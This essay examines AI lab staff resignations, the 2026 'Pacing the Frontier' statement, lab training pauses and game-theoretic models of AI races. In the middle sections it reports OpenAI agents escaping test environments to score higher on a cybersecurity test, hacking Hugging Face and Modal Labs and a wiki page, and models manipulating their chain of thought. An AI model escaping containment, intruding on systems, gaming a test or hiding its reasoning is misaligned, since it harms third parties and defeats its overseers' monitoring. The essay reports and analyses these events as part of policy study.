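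Influence of this kind works best when caution doesn't put a lab at much of a disadvantage. Anthropic's rivals could copy its tests, classifiers and published reports without falling behind, and some of them did. They have not seen a leading lab accept a long delay while others continued. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to accept such a delay, it gave rivals a respectable argument for not making the same promise.

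Nobody knows what the founders would have done if they had not started Anthropic. Much of its safety research might have happened elsewhere, but probably later and with less access to powerful models. But starting Anthropic also took a group of unusually cautious people out of OpenAI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman three years later, it badly needed senior researchers who would defend its authority to the staff, and some of the most likely candidates were running a competitor.

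## What staff have given up: refused offers and resignations

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. Some researchers at frontier labs have already had to choose between money and other aims, either because a competitor offered them a fortune to move or because they no longer wanted to do their jobs.

### Meta's offers

By the spring of 2025 Meta's AI models had fallen behind, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting researchers himself. In June Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Altman had an interest in making the refusals sound noble. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta that month with two colleagues, denied that they had received such a bonus. But some offers were that large. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a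 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines Lab, turned down an even larger offer from Meta. According to The Wall Street Journal, it could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, although Meta called that description inaccurate. A count of refusals in August would have included Tulloch, but he joined Meta in October.

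Both those who refused Meta's offers and those who accepted them gave reasons other than money. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that colleagues who refused thought the best they could do at Meta was make money, whereas at Anthropic they might affect the future of humanity. Dario Amodei said that some of his staff would not even talk to Zuckerberg. He declined to match individual offers because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Zuckerberg said that recruits asked him for as few subordinates and as many chips as possible. A researcher who wanted to run large experiments without managing anyone might have moved to Meta for much less money. High pay was not enough to keep at least two recruits, who went back to OpenAI within a month, according to Wired.

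Of the first eleven recruits Zuckerberg announced for Meta's new AI group, seven came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. OpenAI was a much larger company, though, and Meta may have approached more people there. SignalFire, an investment firm, reported in May 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures predate most of Meta's offers, so they reflect ordinary job changes rather than refusals of very large offers. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is also too small to show that a safety mission keeps people.

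Many of those who refused already held valuable shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. Shares worth $10 million at the first valuation would have been worth about $157 million at the second, ignoring dilution from new shares issued in between. That growth was uncertain, but a researcher who expected even part of it had a financial reason to stay. OpenAI also raised pay to keep its staff. And an extra $100 million matters less to someone who already has $20 million. The refusals show that money does not decide everything for these researchers, but we cannot tell from the refusals how much they valued the mission or their colleagues.

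Refused offers are even weaker evidence of caution. Someone who turns Meta down to keep building OpenAI's next model may have given up a fortune but has not slowed AI development, whereas people who resign over safety at least stop doing the work.

### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to promise never to criticise OpenAI, even though refusing put his vested shares at risk. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, estimates that the shares were worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. His case is the strongest evidence of motive among these, because he knew how much he could lose, could not easily afford to lose it and gained only the freedom to speak. Joseph Rotblat had agreed to a similar silence when he left Los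 Alamos.

OpenAI's terms for departing staff became public in May, and the company then said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo's refusal therefore changed how OpenAI treated people who left, though not how it built AI. AIWI also credits his case with influencing California's AI whistleblower law, but acknowledges that the direct link is unknown.

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and he joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work. He lost a senior position but found a comparable one, so his sacrifice was probably smaller than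 Kokotajlo's. His resignation did not make OpenAI spend longer on testing, and in April 2025, according to AIWI, insiders told reporters that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days.

### Sharma and Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In his letter, quoted in Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let "our values govern our actions". He said that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, but did not name a decision he objected to. He was proud of his work, felt he had achieved what he came to do, and wanted to write and study poetry. It is hard to tell how much he left because of Anthropic and how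 much because he wanted a different life.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. She wrote in The New York Times that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". Her worry was about an ordinary business that earns money from attention, and had little to do with AI escaping human control.

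Sharma had joined Anthropic in 2023 and Hitzig had spent about two years at OpenAI, so both probably gave up more in future shares than in existing ones. Neither company changed course. Altman had once called advertisements a "last resort" but had since defended them as a way to pay for free access, and OpenAI went ahead with them. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause later that month.

### Jacob Coxon

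On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry, so unlike Leike, he was not joining a competitor.

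Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, though *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites reports that he had joined only in July. He also said that employees had to stay for six months before any shares vested. The value of the shares he gave up is not public, but it could have been large. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing for an IPO at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.

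He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he was not risking everything he had. The shares also gave him a possible motive to hurt Anthropic, but he was harsher about OpenAI, its main competitor. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, teaching AI researchers about the danger will not by itself make them slow down, because people who take the danger seriously and trust their own company may conclude that the company has to win.

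Coxon's evidence has limits, which he largely acknowledged. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that pressure to race would later force it to "cut corners". The only other concern he had mentioned was "excessive paranoia" about rivals. He was therefore describing a mood and making a prediction, and he had spent only a short time in a job outside the safety teams.

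Coxon may also have wanted attention. paddo reports that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, so he had planned the publicity. His first post had 169 million views within five days. He could not have expected so many, since Leike's resignation post had reached about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because Americans had turned against AI data centres during 2026. He also warns that a claim can spread widely without being any more credible than earlier ones.

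### The colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's warning was correct about what the company's staff believed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

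Hubinger and Marks had little to gain from confirming a departing colleague's criticism while their employer was preparing to sell shares, so their replies make it much less likely that Coxon invented the private fears he described. The 10% figure is still unreliable because it is one person's estimate of an unprecedented event.

Newport, who had accused the companies of doom trolling in June, thought the replies were worse than the resignation. He titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. His objection is harder to dismiss when applied to individuals. Someone who thinks their employer's product has a one in ten chance of killing everyone needs a very good reason to keep working there. Hubinger's reason would have to be that the chance is higher without him, or without Anthropic.

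Amodei also agreed with Coxon about the danger, but not about whether Anthropic should keep going. paddo quotes him telling CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon had suggested that safety might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei had written the day before that pacing did not mean halting training.

### The demand for specifics

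Critics most often complained that Coxon had revealed nothing. Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon had not exposed any wrongdoing by either company. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warnings, so that regulators would have something to act on.

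This is a fair comment on his usefulness to regulators but not on his honesty, because he had told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He objected to what the companies were openly trying to build and to private firms deciding by themselves to build it, and a leaked email would not settle whether they should. Forlini gave him credit for giving up his shares and thought that a resignation that revealed no secrets might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

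### Leaving or staying

Each time a concerned researcher resigns over safety, the share of the lab's staff who are concerned falls. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are seriously concerned about safety and the ten most concerned resign. The concerned share falls from 30% to 22%, or to 20% if the lab replaces them with people who are not concerned. Its leaders then hear fewer objections, although the danger has not changed. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and that they would also have been its most effective critics.

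*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, argues that everyone would be better off if Coxon had stayed and raised his concerns inside Anthropic, unless the company was ignoring him completely. Insiders see new models before anyone else, know which tests the company skipped and can object before a decision is final, while outsiders usually learn of the decision afterwards.

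But researchers who stay contribute their skill and reputation. When Hubinger makes Claude more reliable, he makes it easier to sell. Recruits who worry about AI can take his presence as a sign that Anthropic is a decent place to work. The thought that a less careful person would take his job is a personal version of the less-careful-rival argument. It has the same weakness, because he has to judge his own carefulness while enjoying a good salary, interesting work and colleagues he likes.

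The best case for leaving is that it ends this contribution and makes a warning believable. Unlike current staff, Coxon could say that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

Whether to stay or leave should depend partly on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so staying would have added directly to the danger he feared, and he had little formal say over safety. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would probably train its next model on the same schedule with a weaker alignment team. Coxon's departure and Hubinger's decision to stay could therefore both be right, even though they agree about the danger. Sharma and Leike led safety teams, so their leaving risked more harm to safety work than Coxon's did.

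### What has changed company conduct

AIWI documents six named whistleblower cases from AI and big technology firms, and found that the company changed something in each. It selected its cases from more than 70, so this is not a success rate. The cases suggest that a complaint is more likely to work when it targets one practice that the company can abandon without giving up its main business. Jack Poulson, for example, resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, which Google later dropped. Kokotajlo also objected to a practice of this kind. Coxon wanted the labs to stop racing, which would require them to give up far more.

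It is too early to credit Coxon with a change at Anthropic. The company began to talk more concretely about pacing within days of his resignation, but in July more than 1,100 lab employees had already asked for a way to slow development. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the day before Coxon's post that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had also paused some evaluations that summer after their models broke out of tests.

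Coxon had a clearer effect on politics. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. The Speaker of New York's City Council invited Coxon to testify on October 5 at a hearing with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that one bill before the council would give whistleblowers part of any penalties resulting from their reports. This would help people who cannot afford to lose their equity, but it would also make their sincerity harder to judge. The bill would not have rewarded Coxon, who reported no violation.

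The influence of people who stay is harder to measure because most of it happens in private. The best example so far is Murati, who made sure that an OpenAI model went through a safety review after Altman had wrongly told her it didn't need one. Few resignations have had such a direct effect on a particular model. Other insiders stay and talk to reporters anonymously, like those who revealed the hurried testing of GPT-4o. AIWI counted 16 such cases across the industry in the year to February 2026. In one, an insider revealed that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT to compare leaked articles with internal messages and identify which employees had seen the information.

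OpenAI's staff had the most power over their company in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave together and got their chief executive back within days. Those who resigned over safety left one or two at a time, and a growing lab can replace people at that rate.

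## The 2026 staff statement and the companies' pauses

In July 2026 more than a thousand AI lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement asking the US government to help make a slowdown of AI possible. The signers kept their jobs, and most went on building more capable models, so their motives are harder to tell than those of people who resigned. In the same month OpenAI paused part of its training because its AI agents had broken into other companies.

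### The break-in and OpenAI's first pause

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and the cloud computing firm Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

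The agents had also compromised OpenAI's research systems. On July 20 the company temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for success. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued.

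OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, so the delay probably mattered more.

Sam Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". In August he told TIME that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum", as Forkast reported. Fear of another incident probably influenced him, but a company whose own systems have been compromised has to stop the affected work whatever its leaders think about AI risk. The longer hold on the largest run is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI kept it in place after the immediate repairs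 while it looked for more evidence that its models would behave safely.

On August 7, after finding signs that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. A lab can therefore be careful with one model without slowing down much overall, though reinforcement learning as a whole did fall sharply during the earlier two-week pause.

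### What the statement asks for

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier.

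The statement asks only that the US government back international work on the technical and political means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask any company to slow down now, and it doesn't specify what those means are or when anyone should use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to have one later.

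This wording allowed people with very different views to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of how much caution the signer wants. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want "an indefinite ban on AI development".

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, so the signers were not defying their employers.

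### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a copy of the public list of signatures, made on the day of publication. By then 1,134 people had signed, all but 18 of them from four companies. thezvi quotes a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Early count | Later count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
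|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (with DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not given | not given | unknown |

The number of signers later reached 1,324, according to Willison. Trask's figures for the share of staff who signed are rough. Google's staff count seems to cover mainly DeepMind, but some signers work elsewhere in the company, such as at Google Cloud, so the true share there is probably lower. thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

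The low shares of staff who signed don't show that everyone else disagreed. Many employees may not have heard of the statement before it came out, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Still, about 3% of OpenAI's staff signed the statement, compared with 97% who signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. The earlier letter had a deadline and a specific demand, and the employees' own company was at stake.

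Almost a quarter of the early signers (267) were anonymous. They could not have been seeking public credit, and some presumably thought signing might harm them even though their employers approved. Jacob Coxon signed under his own name, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

### The signers' reasons

Seventy of the early signers added a public comment. The table groups these comments by the reasons given, which sometimes requires judgement. Three comments each fall into two groups.

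| Reason | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition among developers | 17 | Jon Wolverton (Google): labs are "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks" |
| More time or effort for safety research | 7 | Ethan Perez (Anthropic): "we're going to hit problems we need more time to solve" |
| Distrust of government or concentrated power | 4 | Joseph Krisciunas (OpenAI): "deeply wary of how any government might use technology this powerful" |
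| Rivalry between countries | 3 | Alex Zhao (OpenAI): the larger threat is "a geopolitical arms race with China" |
| The part played by the signer's own company | 1 | Swante Scholz (Google): "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" |

The other 41 comments mostly express alarm at the speed of progress or general support for cooperation. Nobody mentioned their own salary or shares.

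Seventeen people blamed competition, but only Scholz said that his own employer was adding to it. The other sixteen could have said the same, since their employers are also competing. Blaming a race is more comfortable than blaming one's own employer, especially in public. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, came close when she called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do", but she was writing about the whole industry.

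Fear of China was rarer than the public debate suggests. Only Zhao described the country as a threat. Two Google engineers mentioned it as a possible partner, and one of them, Michael Thiessen, wrote that China had "indicated a desire to collaborate on safety and governance".

Some who wanted more research seem to have been motivated partly by curiosity. An anonymous Google employee wrote, "I prefer we spend our time understanding rather than just building". Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted the industry to move more of its effort into safety without doing less research and development.

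These counts don't measure how common each motive is among lab staff. Staff chose whether to sign, and about 6% of the signers chose to comment. Employees who think China would never keep an agreement had little reason to sign. The statement blames competitive pressure, so some commenters may have repeated what they had just read. Comments were also spread unevenly across companies, with Meta's 62 signers writing 14 and Anthropic's 533 writing 22.

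### Why people who want a slowdown keep working

A person can sincerely want AI development to slow down and still work on it at full speed. Suppose each of two labs would rather both slow down than both race, but would rather race than be the only one to slow down. In the table, higher numbers are better, and Lab A's result comes first.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
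| **Lab A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab A expects Lab B to slow down, it does better by slowing down too, which gives it 3 instead of 2. If it expects Lab B to race, it does better by racing, which gives it 1 instead of 0. If Lab B slows down with probability *p*, Lab A can expect 3*p* on average from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Slowing down is therefore better only if *p* is above one half. Two labs that both want a slowdown will still race if each thinks the other is less than 50% likely to slow down.

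Trust is harder to achieve with more labs, because a single lab that doesn't slow down may be enough to spoil the agreement. If a lab has four rivals, and each has an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is 41%.

The labs' situation is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios called it, only if each lab would most like to race while the other slows down. Changing each 2 in the table to a 4 represents that preference. Racing is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p*, the value of slowing down. Lab A will therefore race even if it is certain that Lab B will slow down.

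A lab's motives determine which version applies. A lab that races only because it fears a careless rival can stop once the rival stops, so it fits the original table. A lab that wants to be first, for money or for a place in history, will see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Both kinds of lab would support "Pacing the Frontier", since both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. The first kind needs only a reliable way to check what its rivals are doing, while the second must also face a penalty for breaking the agreement.

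The statement could do some good by itself if most labs are of the first kind, because it shows each lab that people at the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish this "common knowledge". If most labs are of the second kind, the statement won't be enough, however many people sign it.

An individual researcher has even less reason to slow down alone, because colleagues would carry on. One signer, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training but "right now I kind of wish it was harder", though he did not say he had stopped looking for them.

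The table, however, overstates how much a lab loses by pausing briefly. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, held back its largest run for longer, and still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Labs that say they cannot slow down alone may still be able to do so for a month, though perhaps not for a year.

### Jakub Pachocki's essay

On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back, under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Nine days later, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved the control of AI well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026).

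One of Pachocki's reasons was that OpenAI's main method of checking its models is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reads their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but newer models are better at manipulating this reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

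But he also said that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He stressed that he did not think researchers should collectively pursue a great acceleration. He therefore prefers the joint slowdown in the table, but works for a lab that is acting as though it won't happen. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

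Pachocki did not say directly why OpenAI has to stay at the frontier, but he wrote that when it decided around 2017 to seek much more computing power, it saw this as the only way to "influence the impacts of AGI". That reasoning is mission identity, since it assumes that the world is better off if OpenAI has the influence. It also fits OpenAI's commercial interests, because the company earns its money by having one of the best models.

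His strongest argument for continuing was that the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular, because the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument makes sense if attackers will get such systems whatever OpenAI does, but OpenAI's agents were the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July.

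The essay is still fairly good evidence that Pachocki is worried. He published it three days after the release of Astra and admitted that the company's main method of checking such models was getting weaker, which was unlikely to help sell them. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* quotes another OpenAI employee as writing that "there has been no shortage of this attitude" inside the company, although its public statements had not shown it. The post also quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who welcomed the essay but thought the labs were doing the "very bare minimums" on slowdowns, regulation and audits. The promise to hold back "as needed" also lets OpenAI decide when holding back is needed.

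### Objections to the appeals

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores objected that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Pachocki had just endorsed mandatory standards with outside auditors. On the day the staff statement appeared, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also formed an alliance in Washington "in the interest of self-preservation", while the administration was finishing its framework for frontier models.

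A company could oppose state rules and support national or international ones without contradicting itself, because a state rule binds it without binding foreign rivals. Its scientists and lobbyists may also disagree. But an audit wouldn't necessarily slow a lab down, so fear of rivals is a poor reason to oppose one. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. The week before, evidence had emerged that it had failed to disclose an incident in which its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

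On September 8, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". If he is right about China, *p* is zero in the table and the United States should race. But in their statement, the staff asked for tools that could show whether other countries were pausing, which would help to test his claim. They did not ask the United States to pause alone. Bessent's second remark is more of an obstacle, because if he thinks nothing matters except being ahead, he may prefer to race even if China slows down.

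The signers sacrificed little by asking for coordination, since they asked someone else to act at an unspecified time and kept their jobs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement was progress but "softpedaling". He pointed out that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. One of thezvi's readers argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's did in 2023, whereas this one tried to change the policy of a government that did not want to give up control to international bodies.

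Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such statements are very useful because they give politicians political cover to act. This effect depends only on politicians believing the signers, not on what the signers sacrifice. It would be stronger if the signers had also said what they would do if the government refused.

### What has followed

On August 4 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, endorsed the statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). In early September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for more than the signers had, calling on the labs to set up an agreed framework for pacing immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The labs would not need to wait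 for the federal government to do this, although Stephanie Chan, a signer from Google, had named antitrust law as one of the obstacles to coordination.

OpenAI soon had to pause training again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported on September 26 that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend. The improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. Two days later, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The second pause weakens the case that OpenAI had been careful enough when it restarted its largest run in August, but it shows that the company was willing to stop more than once.

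The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both supported pacing in September, but by early December 2026 the labs had apparently not agreed on a framework. Companies paused individually, after specific failures or test results. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind was speeding up its releases with recursive self-improvement, the process the statement's signers wanted to be able to slow.

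## Falling behind: an experimental AI race

The payoff table for restraint distinguished labs that race only because they fear a careless rival from labs that want to be first. Many labs are probably somewhere in between. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents this range with a single number for how much a team minds a rival's success.

### The enmity model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds safe AI, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a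 disaster.

Suppose a team can either win at safety *s* or let a rival win at safety *r*. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *r*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity, so the team prefers to win whenever *s* > *r*(1 − *e*). If the rival is 90% safe and enmity is 0.4, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The team would rather win with a 45% chance of disaster than lose to a rival with a 10% chance.

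This separates two reasons for racing that are easy to confuse. The less-careful-rival argument is about *r*, the rival's safety. A team that cared only about *r* would have an enmity of 0 and would want to win only if it was the safer of the two. A team with an enmity of 0.4 may use the same argument in public, but would want to win even if it was much less safe. A scientist who wants the credit has enmity in this sense, even without hating the rival, and so did Elon Musk in 2016, when he worried about what DeepMind would do with an AI that worked.

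A team can also be wrong about *r*. If it believes the rival is only 50% safe, its threshold falls from 0.54 to 0.30.

To see how much safety teams would give up, Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so cutting precautions makes a team more likely to win but its victory more dangerous. They worked out the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. For example, if no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety.

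The table shows the probability of disaster under their formulas with *µ* set to 2. At that value, the largest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.4 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.4 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 16% | 36% | 33% | 67% |
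| Everyone's capability | 19% | 39% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer or leaves the risk unchanged. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

The effect of information is more surprising. Teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. Once they know their own capability, the weak ones see that they need to take risks to have a chance. If they know everyone's capability, a leader with a close competitor has to cut precautions to stay ahead. (At low enmity and low *µ*, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.)

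AI labs publish benchmark scores, which show competitors how close the race is. The model covers only what teams know about capability, so it doesn't make a general case for secrecy. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted to be able to check whether others had slowed down, which requires a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

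### The rules of the experiment

The model assumes that teams calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and paired them. Each player represented a company in a "technological race", which the instructions did not link to AI.

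In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player's company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Players also earned 1 unit each per round if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

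Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only the winner faced this risk, or both players if they tied.

A six-round game with a maximum risk of 60% might go like this:

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | Payments (A, B) | Total steps (A, B) |
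|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.5, 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 3, 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.5, 6 |
| 6 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 8, 7.5 |

A wins by half a step and has 110.4 units, including the prize. A chose Unsafe in four of the six rounds, so the risk of a setback is 60% × 4/6 = 40%, and A's expected earnings are 66.2 units. B keeps 8.6 units and faces no risk. If A had chosen Safe in the last round, the players would have tied. A's risk would have been 30%, but A's expected earnings would have fallen to 41.3 units.

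Both players play the same number of rounds, so whoever chooses Unsafe more often always wins. The rules therefore guarantee Fernández Domingos and Han's finding that winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers did.

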